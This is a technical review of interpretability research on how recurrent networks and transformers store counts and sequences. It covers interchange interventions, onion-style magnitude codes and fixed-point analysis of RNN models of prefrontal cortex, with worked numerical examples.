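|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4 |
| Count | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shown | 5 | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Answered | 1 | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

### Swapping between different steps

In this example the source state comes from the sixth token after the start and the base state from the seventh. Grant and colleagues picked the two steps independently, so the gap could be much larger. They ran the source up to step u and the base up to step t, and used DAS to find the subspace to copy:

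h_new(t) = R⁻¹( P₀ R h_base(t) + P₁ R h_source(u) ).

The network then continued from h_new(t) with its ordinary update rule.

Swapping the hidden state is legitimate because earlier tokens can influence later outputs only through it. Everything the network retains about the first five tokens is in h(t), so no other record can conflict with the swapped value. The update rule is also the same at every step and has no access to the step number, except as far as the hidden state encodes it. A state from step 6 is therefore a possible input at step 7 or step 30.

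The same fact explains why the same rotation R must be used at every step. If the network has a count, the update rule must be able to add one to it at any point in the sequence, so a count of 3 should have a similar representation at step 3 and at step 20. Chang and colleagues instead searched for the carries in binary addition separately at each step, so their method could have succeeded even if the network used four unrelated codes. A shared rotation would fail in that case. Sharing the rotation also makes the high-level model a program that repeatedly updates one variable, which covers sequences of any length.

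The intervention is made at a single step. In the two coupled units with weights of 0.5, a single-step disturbance faded, but a counter should keep the copied value and continue counting from it. Grant and colleagues scored a trial as correct only if every later token that the program determines was right, including the end token.

### Which program fits

They trained five networks of each kind, mostly with 128 numbers in the hidden state, and fitted each alignment on 10,000 pairs of runs. The results below are for new pairs. In the "linear" columns, R need not be a rotation. Where a cell has two scores, the first is for the number shown and the second is for the number answered.

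| Network | Response token | One counter, rotation | Two counters, rotation | One counter, linear | Two counters, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Different | 0.95 | 0.48, 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.92, 0.92 |
| GRU | Same | 0.37 | 0.25, 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.97, 0.98 |
| LSTM | Different | 0.99 | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| LSTM | Same | 0.96 | 0.86, 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.98, 0.97 |

With rotations only, the single counter scores clearly higher than two counters when the response token is different. The two-counter scores near 0.5 overstate how well that program fits. While both runs are still in the demonstration, the number shown equals the count and the number answered is zero, so the two-counter program predicts correctly even though it is wrong.

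Finding neurons that follow the count is also not enough. In a small LSTM with vectors of 20 numbers, two neurons visibly tracked the count, but swapping both gave an IIA of only 0.399, and the errors had no pattern such as being off by one. Using a learned linear map to swap a single direction in the same network gave an IIA of 0.826.

Even the good alignments were imprecise for large numbers. In the GRUs, IIA fell fairly smoothly as the counts and the difference between the source and base counts grew. Human judgments of number show similar effects. The network may store large counts less exactly, but the decline could also occur because small counts are more common, both in the network's training and in the data used to fit the rotation, since every sequence that reaches 15 also passes through 1, 2 and 3. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

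The GRUs that used the same token throughout fit neither program under rotation. Grant and colleagues plotted the state of one such network along its two main directions of variation. The state moved along a line during the demonstration and jumped at the trigger to the start of a parallel line. It then moved in the same direction again instead of counting back down, at a speed that depended on the number.

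They wrote a third program to imitate this. After N demonstration tokens, it resets its progress to zero and then advances by 20/N per response, up to 20. For N = 5, it passes through 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. This program is better motivated than the other two because it came from looking at the network, but it reached only 58.1% under rotation. One reason may be that the program always stops at 20, while the stopping point in the plot also varied with N.

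### Transformers count again at every step

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, solved the same task differently. At each position, a transformer's attention mechanism can use information from every earlier position directly, so that information does not all have to pass through a hidden state.

Grant and colleagues took a two-layer transformer and replaced its entire state after the first layer, at one position, with the state from another sequence. The transformer continued the original sequence in 96.4% of trials, whereas a recurrent network would have continued as if it had read the other one. The transformer's states fit the single counter badly (an IIA of 0.13), but they fit a program that assigns +1 to each demonstration token and −1 to each response token and recomputes the sum at every step. IIA for the individual token values was 0.80. It rose to 0.935 in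 transformers trained with filler tokens scattered through the demonstration, which prevented them from inferring the count from the position.

Grant and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer couldn't have kept a running total over this many steps. If each total must be computed from the previous one, each additional step needs another attention layer.

### Why both programs fit

The linear columns in the table are harder to interpret. Once Grant and colleagues allowed almost any invertible linear map, the single counter reached 0.99 in every case, but the two counters also reached at least 0.92, and more than 0.95 in the GRUs that had fit nothing before. They point out that the count is the number shown minus the number answered, and that a linear map can define each variable partly in terms of the others. They don't conclude that the same-token GRUs have a separate count and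 phase like the other networks.

For a single swapped direction, the difference between the two kinds of map is easy to write down:

h_new = h_base + a · ( r · (h_source − h_base) ), with r · a = 1.

The vector r determines what the experimenter reads from the two states, and a determines the direction in which the difference between the readings is added. A rotation requires a and r to be the same unit vector, while a linear map allows them to point in different directions.

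Suppose an invented network's state is just two numbers. The count c determines when the network stops, and a faint trace e equals a tenth of the number shown but affects nothing, so the network has one working counter. In the earlier example, the base state is (4, 0.5) and the source state is (1, 0.3). With r = (0, 1) and a = (10, 1), the map reads the difference in the trace, −0.2, and adds (−2, −0.2) to the base state. The new state is (2, 0.3), so the network gives two more responses, as the two-counter program predicts. The same r and a work for every pair of runs. No rotation can do this, because a rotation that reads only the trace also writes only to the trace.

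The trained networks probably contain something like the trace. If their states held only count and phase, "five shown, one answered" and "six shown, two answered" would be the same state, but the two-counter program requires different results from them after the same swap. So the high linear scores show that the state retains more than the difference, but not that the network uses the extra information.

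Linear maps can still fail. The program with a variable step size reached 72.2% in a different-token GRU and 89.4% in a same-token GRU, and the single counter scored higher in both.

### When any algorithm fits any network

If a linear map can fit two programs, a more flexible map might fit any number of them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network, given five assumptions:

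- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite strings of text can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different states, so no information about the input disappears.
- From every layer, some setting of the activity leads to each possible answer.
- The algorithm's variables can be assigned to neurons in an order that agrees with the order of computation, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
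- The network solves the task.

In the proof, the map can carry out the algorithm itself because the state identifies the input. It can decode the input, compute the variable that the experimenter is looking for, and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map sends the result to a state that produces the required answer. This construction works regardless of how the network reached its answers.

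In experiments, Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to reach an IIA of 100% on language models with random, untrained weights, in a task that requires working out which of two people receives something. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that can't do the task, a case the theorem doesn't cover. On hierarchical equality, flexible maps removed the decline from the first layer to the third. Unrestricted maps let researchers align a network with whatever algorithm they propose, but linear maps may miss what the network stores non-linearly.

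One reply is that the proof only shows that such a map exists. The map can behave like an enormous lookup table and may not work on inputs outside the table. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that hadn't occurred in the fitting data, IIA was low. The same problem arose in older philosophical debates about what it takes for a physical object to run a computation, where "triviality arguments" showed that a loose enough mapping lets almost any object count as running one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the choice of admissible mappings as the central question and argue for approaching it through generalisation and prediction. I find this reply the most useful because experimenters can apply it by fitting the map on some numbers and testing it on others.

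The theorem covers only acyclic models and allows a separate map for each layer, which in an unrolled recurrent network would mean a separate map for each step. The counting experiments use the same map at every step. This makes a spurious fit harder, but it is still possible because a state that encoded the whole sequence would also encode the step.

Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't remove the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe the same kind of shortcut as the one in the invented network above. They imagine a language model with an extra neuron that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. A linear map can join that neuron to the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping "gender" then changes "is" to "are", although the model never uses gender to choose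 the verb form. In trained models, they found such parasite features in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using DAS with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

### Comparing two networks without a program

Two networks can fit the same program and still store its variables differently. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, tests this by swapping activity between networks. Each network gets its own rotation (with a scaling factor), and part of network B's state goes into network A:

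h_new = R_A⁻¹( P₀ R_A h_A + P₁ R_B h_B ).

The swap has to work in both directions and within each network, and Grant reports the result for the worst direction. An older technique, model stitching, trains a map in only one direction and replaces the whole state. It succeeded almost perfectly with a map of rank two, whereas the two-way method needed about four dimensions. Stitching can exploit information that the source network carries but doesn't use, much as a parasite feature does.

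Swapping hidden states worked between GRUs trained on the same counting task from different random starting points. Grant then compared these GRUs with others that had to round the number to a multiple of three or give its remainder after division by four. Each of these networks fit a program with a single number variable, but the value of that variable transferred less well between tasks than within one, so saying that a network has a counter is a fairly coarse description. Swaps between GRUs and transformers mostly failed, as expected if only the GRUs keep a running count, even though their hidden states were rather similar by two standard measures of correlation.

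### Hidden states that the network never visits

A swap combines parts of two states and can create a state that no input produces. In the invented network, c is always ten times e during the demonstration. Copying a count of 1 into a base run that has seen five tokens gives (1, 0.5), which never occurs naturally at that stage.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions commonly produce states outside the network's natural range. For example, if the natural states fill a disc, swapping one coordinate between two points on its edge can produce a point 1.41 radii from the centre. They found such states with three common methods, including DAS. Some are harmless because later computation ignores the affected directions, as the invented network ignores e. Others activate units that are inactive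 on all natural inputs, and these units may produce the predicted answer through a mechanism that the network never normally uses. A swap can also appear harmless in one context but change the answer in another.

Their remedy adds a penalty to DAS. For each swap, they average natural states that already have the intended combination of values, and penalise the swapped state's distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA, provided the penalty was small.

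Closeness to natural states is not a reliable sign that a swap is sound, however. The misleading swap in the invented network produced (2, 0.3), the natural state after three tokens have been shown and one answered. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found a similar problem in four language models. They planted hidden pathways that were inactive on all the test sentences, then looked for swaps that succeeded only through these pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of distance from natural states did worse than guessing at identifying these swaps. In versions where single units revealed the planted pathway, 81–100% of DAS's successes on that task depended mainly on that pathway. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found almost no successes that depended on single units leaving their natural range, so the danger may often be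 smaller than the planted cases suggest.

All of this concerns a single pass through a network. In a recurrent network the swapped state goes back into the update rule, possibly dozens of times, and the error could shrink or grow. For a small departure δ from a natural state,

δ(t+1) ≈ J(t) δ(t),

where the matrix J(t) contains the derivatives of the update rule with respect to the hidden state. Departures fade in directions that J repeatedly shrinks and build up in directions that it stretches. Along the count itself the factor should be close to 1, because counts of 14 and 15 have to stay distinct until the end. An error of half a count would then persist, unless the network rounds it off. In the invented network the mismatch stays exactly as it is: (1, 0.5) becomes (2, 0.6), then (3, 0.7).

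The counting results give some indirect evidence that errors rarely grow enough after a swap to move the end of the sequence. A trial passes only if every later token is right, and with a different response token, 95% of count swaps in the GRUs and 99% in the LSTMs passed. The lower scores for large numbers might still reflect a slow build-up of error, since a larger count leaves more steps for it, or the networks might encode large numbers less exactly. An experimenter could separate these explanations by measuring how far the state is from natural ones after each step following the swap.

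## Recurrent networks that repeat a sequence

To repeat a sequence, a network must keep every token and their order in the same hidden state, whereas counting requires only one number and a phase. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs of several sizes to repeat sequences in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. In the smallest GRUs, swapping linear subspaces failed almost completely, although the networks repeated their input nearly perfectly. Csordás and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the view that networks store every concept as a direction in their activity.

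Each network reads up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 symbols, then a marker for when to start repeating. From then on, its input at each step is its previous output. The hidden states ranged in size from 48 to 1,024 numbers. Networks of size 48 repeated 95% of new sequences without error, those of size 64 repeated 97%, and the larger ones made almost no mistakes.

All the interventions change the hidden state once, right after the last input token, when it has to contain the whole sequence.

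### A subspace for each position, or for each pair

Csordás and colleagues first tested the hypothesis that each position has its own linear subspace. They used a variant of DAS that also learns the size of each subspace, by assigning every rotated coordinate to one position or to none. Because the first token is always present and later ones often aren't, a network might well give the early positions larger subspaces.

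Suppose the output after the swap should be b d a c, and the swap covers positions 1 and 3. The base input then has d and c in positions 2 and 4, the source input has b and a in positions 1 and 3, and all other tokens in both inputs are random. The experimenter copies the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from source to base. A trial counts as correct only if the network outputs exactly b d a c.

The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. This would suit a network that receives its own output as input, since after producing d it could look up the pair that begins with d. Pairs can't be the whole solution, because a repeated token can begin two of them, as a does in a b a c. Every token except the first and last belongs to two pairs, so replacing it means swapping two subspaces, and the source must have the same neighbouring tokens as the base.

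The third hypothesis was that all positions share one set of directions and differ in magnitude. The table gives the accuracy of all three interventions, averaged over five networks of each size.

| Hidden size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
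| Position as magnitude | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The largest networks have a subspace for each position. Their perfect scores for pairs add nothing to this finding, because a pair swap copies everything a single-position swap copies, and more. The pair hypothesis is informative only at sizes 128 and 256, where it works much better than the single-position hypothesis. Neither hypothesis explains the networks of size 48 or 64.

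### How closing gates turn position into magnitude

The idea for the third hypothesis came from looking at the update gates. A GRU computes its new state as

h(t) = (1 − z(t)) ⊙ h(t−1) + z(t) ⊙ u(t),

where u(t) is the new content, z(t) is the gate and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. If we follow one entry to the end of the input, the content written at step j has the weight

z(j) × (1 − z(j+1)) × (1 − z(j+2)) × …

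In the network with 1,024 numbers, the gates of different entries shut abruptly at different steps. An entry whose gate is 1 up to the second token and 0 afterwards gives that token a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, so it stores only the token at position 2. In the network with 64 numbers, all the gates close gradually and together. For example, gate values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give the three tokens weights of 0.891, 0.099 and 0.01. The tokens overlap in the same entries, each with roughly a tenth of the weight of the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

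A small example shows how this works. Let the tokens be a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (−1, 0), and store the first at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.1. The sequence a b becomes

(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.1).

The network outputs the token whose direction best matches the state, here a. It then receives a as input and subtracts it at scale 1. This leaves (0, 0.1), which best matches b. To replace a token, the experimenter adds the difference between the new and the old token at the scale for that position:

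| | State | First output | State after subtracting it | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sequence a b | (1, 0.1) | a | (0, 0.1) | b |
| Second token changed: add 0.1 × (c − b) | (0.9, 0) | a | (−0.1, 0) | c |
| First token changed: add 1 × (c − a) | (−1, 0.1) | c | (0, 0.1) | b |

A subspace swap can't do this. Take the source sequence b c, whose state is (−0.1, 1), and try to copy only its second token into a b. Copying the first coordinate gives (−0.1, 0.1), and the network no longer outputs a. No other direction solves the problem. For any vector r that reads from the state,

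r · h = r · (first token) + 0.1 × r · (second token),

so whatever registers a difference in the second token registers the same difference in the first token ten times as strongly. This holds for any linear map, not only for rotations.

For an edit to this code to work, the network must also receive the output it produces after the edit as feedback. In the last row of the table, the network outputs c and then subtracts c, which is what the edited state contains. If the experimenter fed back the original a instead, the state would become (−2, 0.1) and the network would output c again.

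### Testing the magnitude code

For the trained GRUs, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector E for each of the 30 tokens and a scale for each position:

h_new = h + s(j) ⊙ (E_new − E_old), with s(j) = gγ^j + βj + b.

Here g, γ, β and b each have one value per entry of the state, and γ^j makes the scale fall exponentially with the position j. At size 64 this gives 2,176 learned parameters, close to the 2,016 of a rotation in 64 dimensions, so its success doesn't come from having many more parameters. With γ and β fixed at 1, which removes the decay, accuracy at size 64 fell from 87% to 21%.

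In this edit, the experimenter chooses which token to remove and which to add, whereas an interchange intervention copies activity from a source run. Csordás and colleagues argue that the two are equivalent. They built a probe that reads the state as the network does, by guessing the strongest token, subtracting it and guessing the next. It recovered 97% of whole sequences at size 64. Where the probe reads both runs correctly, swapping one of its tokens between them changes the state exactly as the edit does. So interventions still work on these networks, but the alignment between tokens and activity has to be non-linear. Sufficiently flexible maps can fit any algorithm, but this one is more credible because it uses the same token vectors at every position and works on sequences outside the training data.

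The edit also scores 0.94 at size 1,024, where each position has its own subspace. Because each entry decays at its own rate, a combination of entries can imitate gates that close at different times. A high score for the edit is therefore weak evidence of a magnitude code. For the small networks, the main evidence for such a code comes from the gates and the failure of the linear methods.

### A control without feedback

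DAS might have failed because it is bad at finding small subspaces. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that receive only blank input while repeating the sequence, so they can't use their own output to remove a layer. With a hidden state of 64 numbers, these networks still solved the task, and the linear methods worked much better on them.

| Test at hidden size 64 | With feedback | Without feedback |
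|---|---|---|
| Swap, subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Swap, subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Magnitude edit | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe for the whole sequence | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Small non-linear network as probe | 0.04 | 0.95 |

DAS can thus find subspaces in a state of this size when they exist. It could still have missed some in the networks with feedback, but the probe results make that unlikely. The results also show that probes can mislead, because someone who used only the two standard probes would conclude that these networks had forgotten the sequence, even though the networks go on to repeat it.

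The control weakens the explanation that the magnitude code arises because the state has too few dimensions. Csordás and colleagues point out that storing 30 symbols in nine positions would need far more separate directions than a small state has dimensions, whereas the magnitude code needs only 30. But the networks without feedback have the same shortage of dimensions, and they store the sequence in a form that a linear probe can mostly read. The shortage may still encourage the magnitude code, but feedback makes the code usable.

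It isn't clear how many tokens the code can hold. Csordás and colleagues wrote a toy version in which each token is stored at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. Any factor below 0.5 ensures that the scales of all later tokens add up to less than that of the current one. The ninth token has a scale of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. The GRUs learned their code even with 16-bit numbers, which are too coarse to record such a small amount on top of a value near 1. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the code is spread across many entries of the state.

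### Words, and a code that also rotates

Csordás and colleagues expected similar codes in LSTMs but didn't test for them. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) tests for them in an LSTM that repeats English words sound by sound. One half of the network reads the word and the other repeats it, and each half has 128 units. The edits replaced one sound, for example turning "ant" into "ast".

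They found that each successive sound changes the state by a smaller amount, as in the onion code. Three untrained networks didn't show this decline, so it results from training. But the vector for a given sound also rotated as its position changed, until the vectors for distant positions were almost at right angles. They therefore tried an edit, which they call a spiral, that shrinks and rotates the sound's vector according to its position.

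| Intervention | Word to non-word | Non-word to word | Word to word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Subspace for each pair | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Onion edit | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Spiral edit | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The last column shows that subspaces don't fail completely when both sequences are real words. The network may store familiar words in a way that makes them easier to reach by any method. The spiral edit's accuracy also rose from 0.72 to 0.87 when Momeni and colleagues left out target words containing three-sound combinations absent from the training words.

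Rotation helps less generally than the name "spiral" suggests. Adding it raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72 with a purely decaying scale, but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.62 with the original onion formula. An edit with a freely chosen scale for every position reached 0.77, so almost a quarter of the changes to non-words still failed. These results all come from one trained network. I think its code is a mixture of the two codes in the GRUs, since only positions that are far apart have nearly separate directions.

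### Linear to write, non-linear to read

An older result seems to contradict the onion code. In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) trained GRUs with 60 hidden units to repeat up to six digits. They then replaced the final state with a sum of one term per digit, each combining a vector for the digit with a vector for its position. The network still produced the right sequence more than 99% of the time when the position vectors gave each digit's position counted from both ends, and 87% of the time when they gave its position from the left only.

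But the onion code is such a sum too. If the position vectors are the numbers 1 and 0.1, the sum for a b is (1, 0.1), as before. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to transformers and large language models, and notes that a linear procedure recovers each item exactly when the position vectors are linearly independent, which two or more single numbers never are. Tokens enter the onion code by addition, so only reading them out is non-linear. The 2018 experiment replaced the whole state at once, so it couldn't show whether one position can be changed without disturbing the others.

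State-space models, a family of recurrent networks whose state follows a linear update, might be expected to show something similar. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, studied small networks that must output what they received k steps earlier. With a linear update, an input that is s steps old contributes

W^s × (its original contribution),

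where W is the update matrix. In networks with two hidden numbers, training produced a W that rotates and shrinks, so old inputs spiral towards zero. This reverses the onion code, in which the earliest token is the strongest. Networks with a non-linear update could instead drop an input abruptly once they no longer needed it.

When the task involved five inputs at once, these non-linear networks kept some for the full delay and ignored the rest. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), they kept all five with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with longer delays. Unlike the GRUs, they don't receive their own output, so they can't peel off layers in the same way. Sharma and colleagues assume that each input of each age has its own direction. Their work makes spirals plausible in state-space models, but they performed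 no swaps, so it doesn't test whether an experimenter could edit a memory through one.

### How the field has responded

Most researchers still use linear methods. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. It lists the GRU paper among six with counterexamples to the strong version, that all concepts are directions. Nearly forty other papers it covers take linearity as a working assumption. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still defines DAS as a search for a linear subspace.

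One reason for this caution is that Sutter and colleagues found that, during training, the scores of linear maps follow a network's performance more closely than those of flexible maps, which are almost perfect throughout. They take this as a hint in favour of linear representations, but say they can't justify it formally. The onion edit avoids the choice between linear and flexible maps because it is non-linear in one specific way, which was motivated beforehand by the network's gates.

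No counterexample can refute the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that researchers specify the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data for each claim, and say whether the network merely contains the concept or also uses it. The repeat task shows how specific such claims have to be. The claim that GRUs store each token in its own subspace is true at size 1,024 and false at size 64, and at size 64 the answer also depends on whether the network receives its own output.

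## Recurrent models of brain circuits, analysed as dynamical systems

The experiments on counting and repetition each began with a hypothesis about what a network stores. Neuroscientists who train recurrent networks as models of brain circuits often have no such hypothesis. They usually describe the network's dynamics by identifying where the hidden state comes to rest and which perturbations move it from one resting point to another. They can do this without naming any variables.

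### Finding the resting places

Sussillo and Barak (2013) set out the standard procedure in *Opening the Black Box*. Their networks run in continuous time, so the network's rule gives each state x a velocity, ẋ = F(x). At a fixed point the velocity is zero.

1. Run the trained network on its task and pick many of the states it passes through as starting points.
2. From each one, adjust x to minimise q(x) = ½|F(x)|², which is half the squared speed. The weights stay as they are.
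3. Keep the points where q reaches zero (fixed points) and those where it is merely very small (slow points).
4. At each fixed point, compute the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives ∂F_i/∂x_j. A small push δ away from the point then changes at the rate Jδ.
5. Find the eigenvalues of J. A push along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes in proportion to e^(λt), so it fades if the real part of λ is negative and grows if it is positive. An imaginary part makes the state rotate.

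A fixed point is an attractor if every small push away from it fades, and a saddle if some pushes fade and others grow. Running a network forward finds only attractors, and running it backward finds only points that repel in every direction, but minimising q also finds saddles. In a network that updates in discrete steps, a push fades if the eigenvalue's absolute value is below 1. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) uses this discrete-time version and starts the minimisation from 10,000 hidden states.

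Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search with two equations:

ẋ1 = (1 − x1²)x2 and ẋ2 = 0.5x1 − x2.

The first row of the Jacobian is (−2x1x2, 1 − x1²) and the second is (0.5, −1).

| Fixed point | Jacobian, by rows | Eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1), (0.5, −1) | 0.37, −1.37 | Saddle |
| (1, 0.5) | (−1, 0), (0.5, −1) | −1, −1 | Attractor |
| (−1, −0.5) | (−1, 0), (0.5, −1) | −1, −1 | Attractor |

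We can think of the attractors as two choices. Near the saddle, the part of a push that grows is proportional to x1 + 0.73x2, and the sign of this sum determines the choice. At (−0.1, 0.2), the sum is 0.046, so a state that starts there ends at (1, 0.5) even though x1 is initially negative.

### Which variable holds the choice

The portrait predicts the effect of any small push at the saddle, but it doesn't show whether x1 or x2 stores the choice. Interchange interventions can test this. The base run starts at (−0.1, 0.2), which leads to the positive choice, and the source run starts at (0.1, −0.2), which leads to the negative one.

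| Time of the swap | x1 copied from source | x2 copied from source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Still positive | Becomes negative |
| After both runs settle | Becomes negative | Still positive |

The choice depends on x2 at first and on x1 later, so an alignment with either variable alone would fail at one of the two times. The phase portrait suggests aligning with x1 + 0.73x2 instead. If the experimenter moves the base state along the saddle's growing direction until this sum has its source value, the choice reverses at both times.

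The Jacobian at (1, 0.5) shows only that small pushes fade. It could not have predicted the results of the late swaps, because copying x1 moves the state by two units, far outside the region where the linear approximation holds. The swaps don't reveal the saddle or how hard a push must be to change the choice.

### Portraits of trained networks

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three signs. Brief pulses of +1 or −1 arrive on three channels, and each output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its channel. A search from 600 starting points found 26 fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each combination of signs. Sixteen are saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two each have four unstable directions and no obvious use.

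To test whether the network uses the saddles, they chose one transition between memories and raised the pulse strength in small steps from 0 to 1. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, until it crossed to the new memory. This is direct evidence for the saddle's role, but only in that transition.

A second network, of 200 units, produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, each set by a constant input. Its fixed points exist only while the input is on, and the state circles them at a distance. The linear approximation still worked, in that the imaginary part of the unstable eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency.

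The third network had to report the average of the last two pulses. An ideal solution would have a plane of fixed points, with one direction for each remembered number. The trained network instead had a sheet of slow points, with only two true fixed points. Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with a patchwork of linear systems, one for each slow point. The patchwork stored a new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but its error in moving the previous pulse into second place was 0.074, about eleven times as large.

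Slow points can matter even when no fixed point exists. In another of their examples,

ẋ1 = x2 − (x1² + 0.25 + a) and ẋ2 = x1 − x2,

there is no fixed point if a is above zero. But at (0.5, 0.5 + a/2) both velocities are only −a/2. The eigenvalues there are 0 and −2 (the paper prints −√2 for the second), so nearby states collapse onto a line and drift slowly along it. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) reserves the word "ghost" for slow points like this one, which attract from every direction except the slow one. An equilibrium model would miss such a memory altogether, although it may last as long as the task requires.

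### Choosing between motion and colour

The standard example of this kind of analysis is *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013). Two macaques watched moving coloured dots and judged either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. Their prefrontal cortex carried signals about both features, including the one they had to ignore. Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task to find out how it could ignore an input it still receives.

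With the cue on and the dots off, the network has a row of fixed points that nearly form a line, and an attractor at each end for the two choices. The position along the line records the evidence so far. Each cue produces its own line. A pulse of evidence p pushes the state off the line, and the state then relaxes back to it. The lasting displacement is

a (s · p), with s · a = 1,

where a is the direction of the line and s is what Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. The two are the right and left eigenvectors of the Jacobian for the eigenvalue near zero.

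The same pulse can count under one cue and not under the other. In an invented two-dimensional example, the line runs along a = (1, 0), and s is (1, 1) under the motion cue and (1, −1) under the colour cue.

| Pulse | Position on the line right after the pulse | After relaxing, motion cue | After relaxing, colour cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Colour, (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

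At first, both pulses move the state equally far along the line. The network then doubles the relevant pulse's effect and cancels the other's.

The formula has the same form as the linear swaps in the counting networks, but here the network's dynamics determine the directions for reading and writing. Using a rotation to copy the position on the line just after an irrelevant pulse would leave the base run with evidence that the source run was about to cancel.

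Mante and colleagues tested their linear approximation by starting the full network at its fixed points and giving it one-millisecond pulses, and the approximation described the responses well. They also trained two variants of the network. One, which had to commit to a choice under time pressure, had a single attractor and a curve of drifting slow points. The other, which was trained on strong, noise-free evidence, had a saddle point between two attractors. Both selected their inputs as the original network did, so the selection vector seems to be a more dependable finding than the line attractor.

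The evidence for this mechanism in the brain is weaker. The sensory signals faded before the dots disappeared in the monkeys but persisted in the network, and one monkey's colour signals were ambiguous. *Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making* describes a network with one model neuron for each recorded neuron. This network had a grid of fixed points for different stimuli instead of a line. Some of the disagreement may come from the method, since Mante and colleagues searched for fixed points with the stimuli off.

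Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two kinds of linear model to prefrontal recordings, one in which the cue changes the recurrent dynamics and one in which it subtly changes the inputs. Both fit equally well, so these recordings don't distinguish them. The size of a change in the input doesn't distinguish them either, because, as *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* points out, such a change affects decisions only through its component along the selection direction.

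### A small circuit inside the large one

A portrait also leaves open which connections produce the fixed points. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, address this by fitting a small recurrent circuit with named nodes to the activity of a large network:

y ≈ Qx, where ẋ = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u).

Here y is the large network's activity, x the activity of the nodes, u the input, and f sets negative values to zero. The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors, so each node has its own direction in the network, much as in DAS. The fit minimises the errors in the network's activity and in its answers.

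In causal abstraction terms, the small circuit is a high-level model with loops, and Q is the alignment. But the researcher chooses only the nodes, and the fit determines the connections between them. Because the fit uses runs without swaps, a good fit alone doesn't show that the circuit is right.

Langdon and Engel trained a 50-unit network on the motion and colour task and gave the circuit eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. It accounted for 96% of the variance in the network's activity on test data. That is less impressive than it sounds, since eight well-chosen directions already contain 97.9% of the variance. A stronger check uses the network's weights W_rec, which the fit never sees. If the circuit is exact, then

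QᵀW_rec Q = w_rec.

The two sides had a correlation of 0.89. In the fitted circuit, each context node inhibits the sensory nodes for the feature the network should ignore.

They then intervened on the connections. Changing the link from node j to node i in the circuit corresponds to adding a multiple of q_i q_jᵀ to W_rec, where q_i is the i-th column of Q. When they weakened the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes, colour began to influence decisions about motion. When they weakened the link from red to the right-hand choice, the network made that choice less often in the colour task. The circuit had predicted both effects. These interventions test the circuit's wiring more directly than interchange interventions do, because they change a mechanism rather than only a value.

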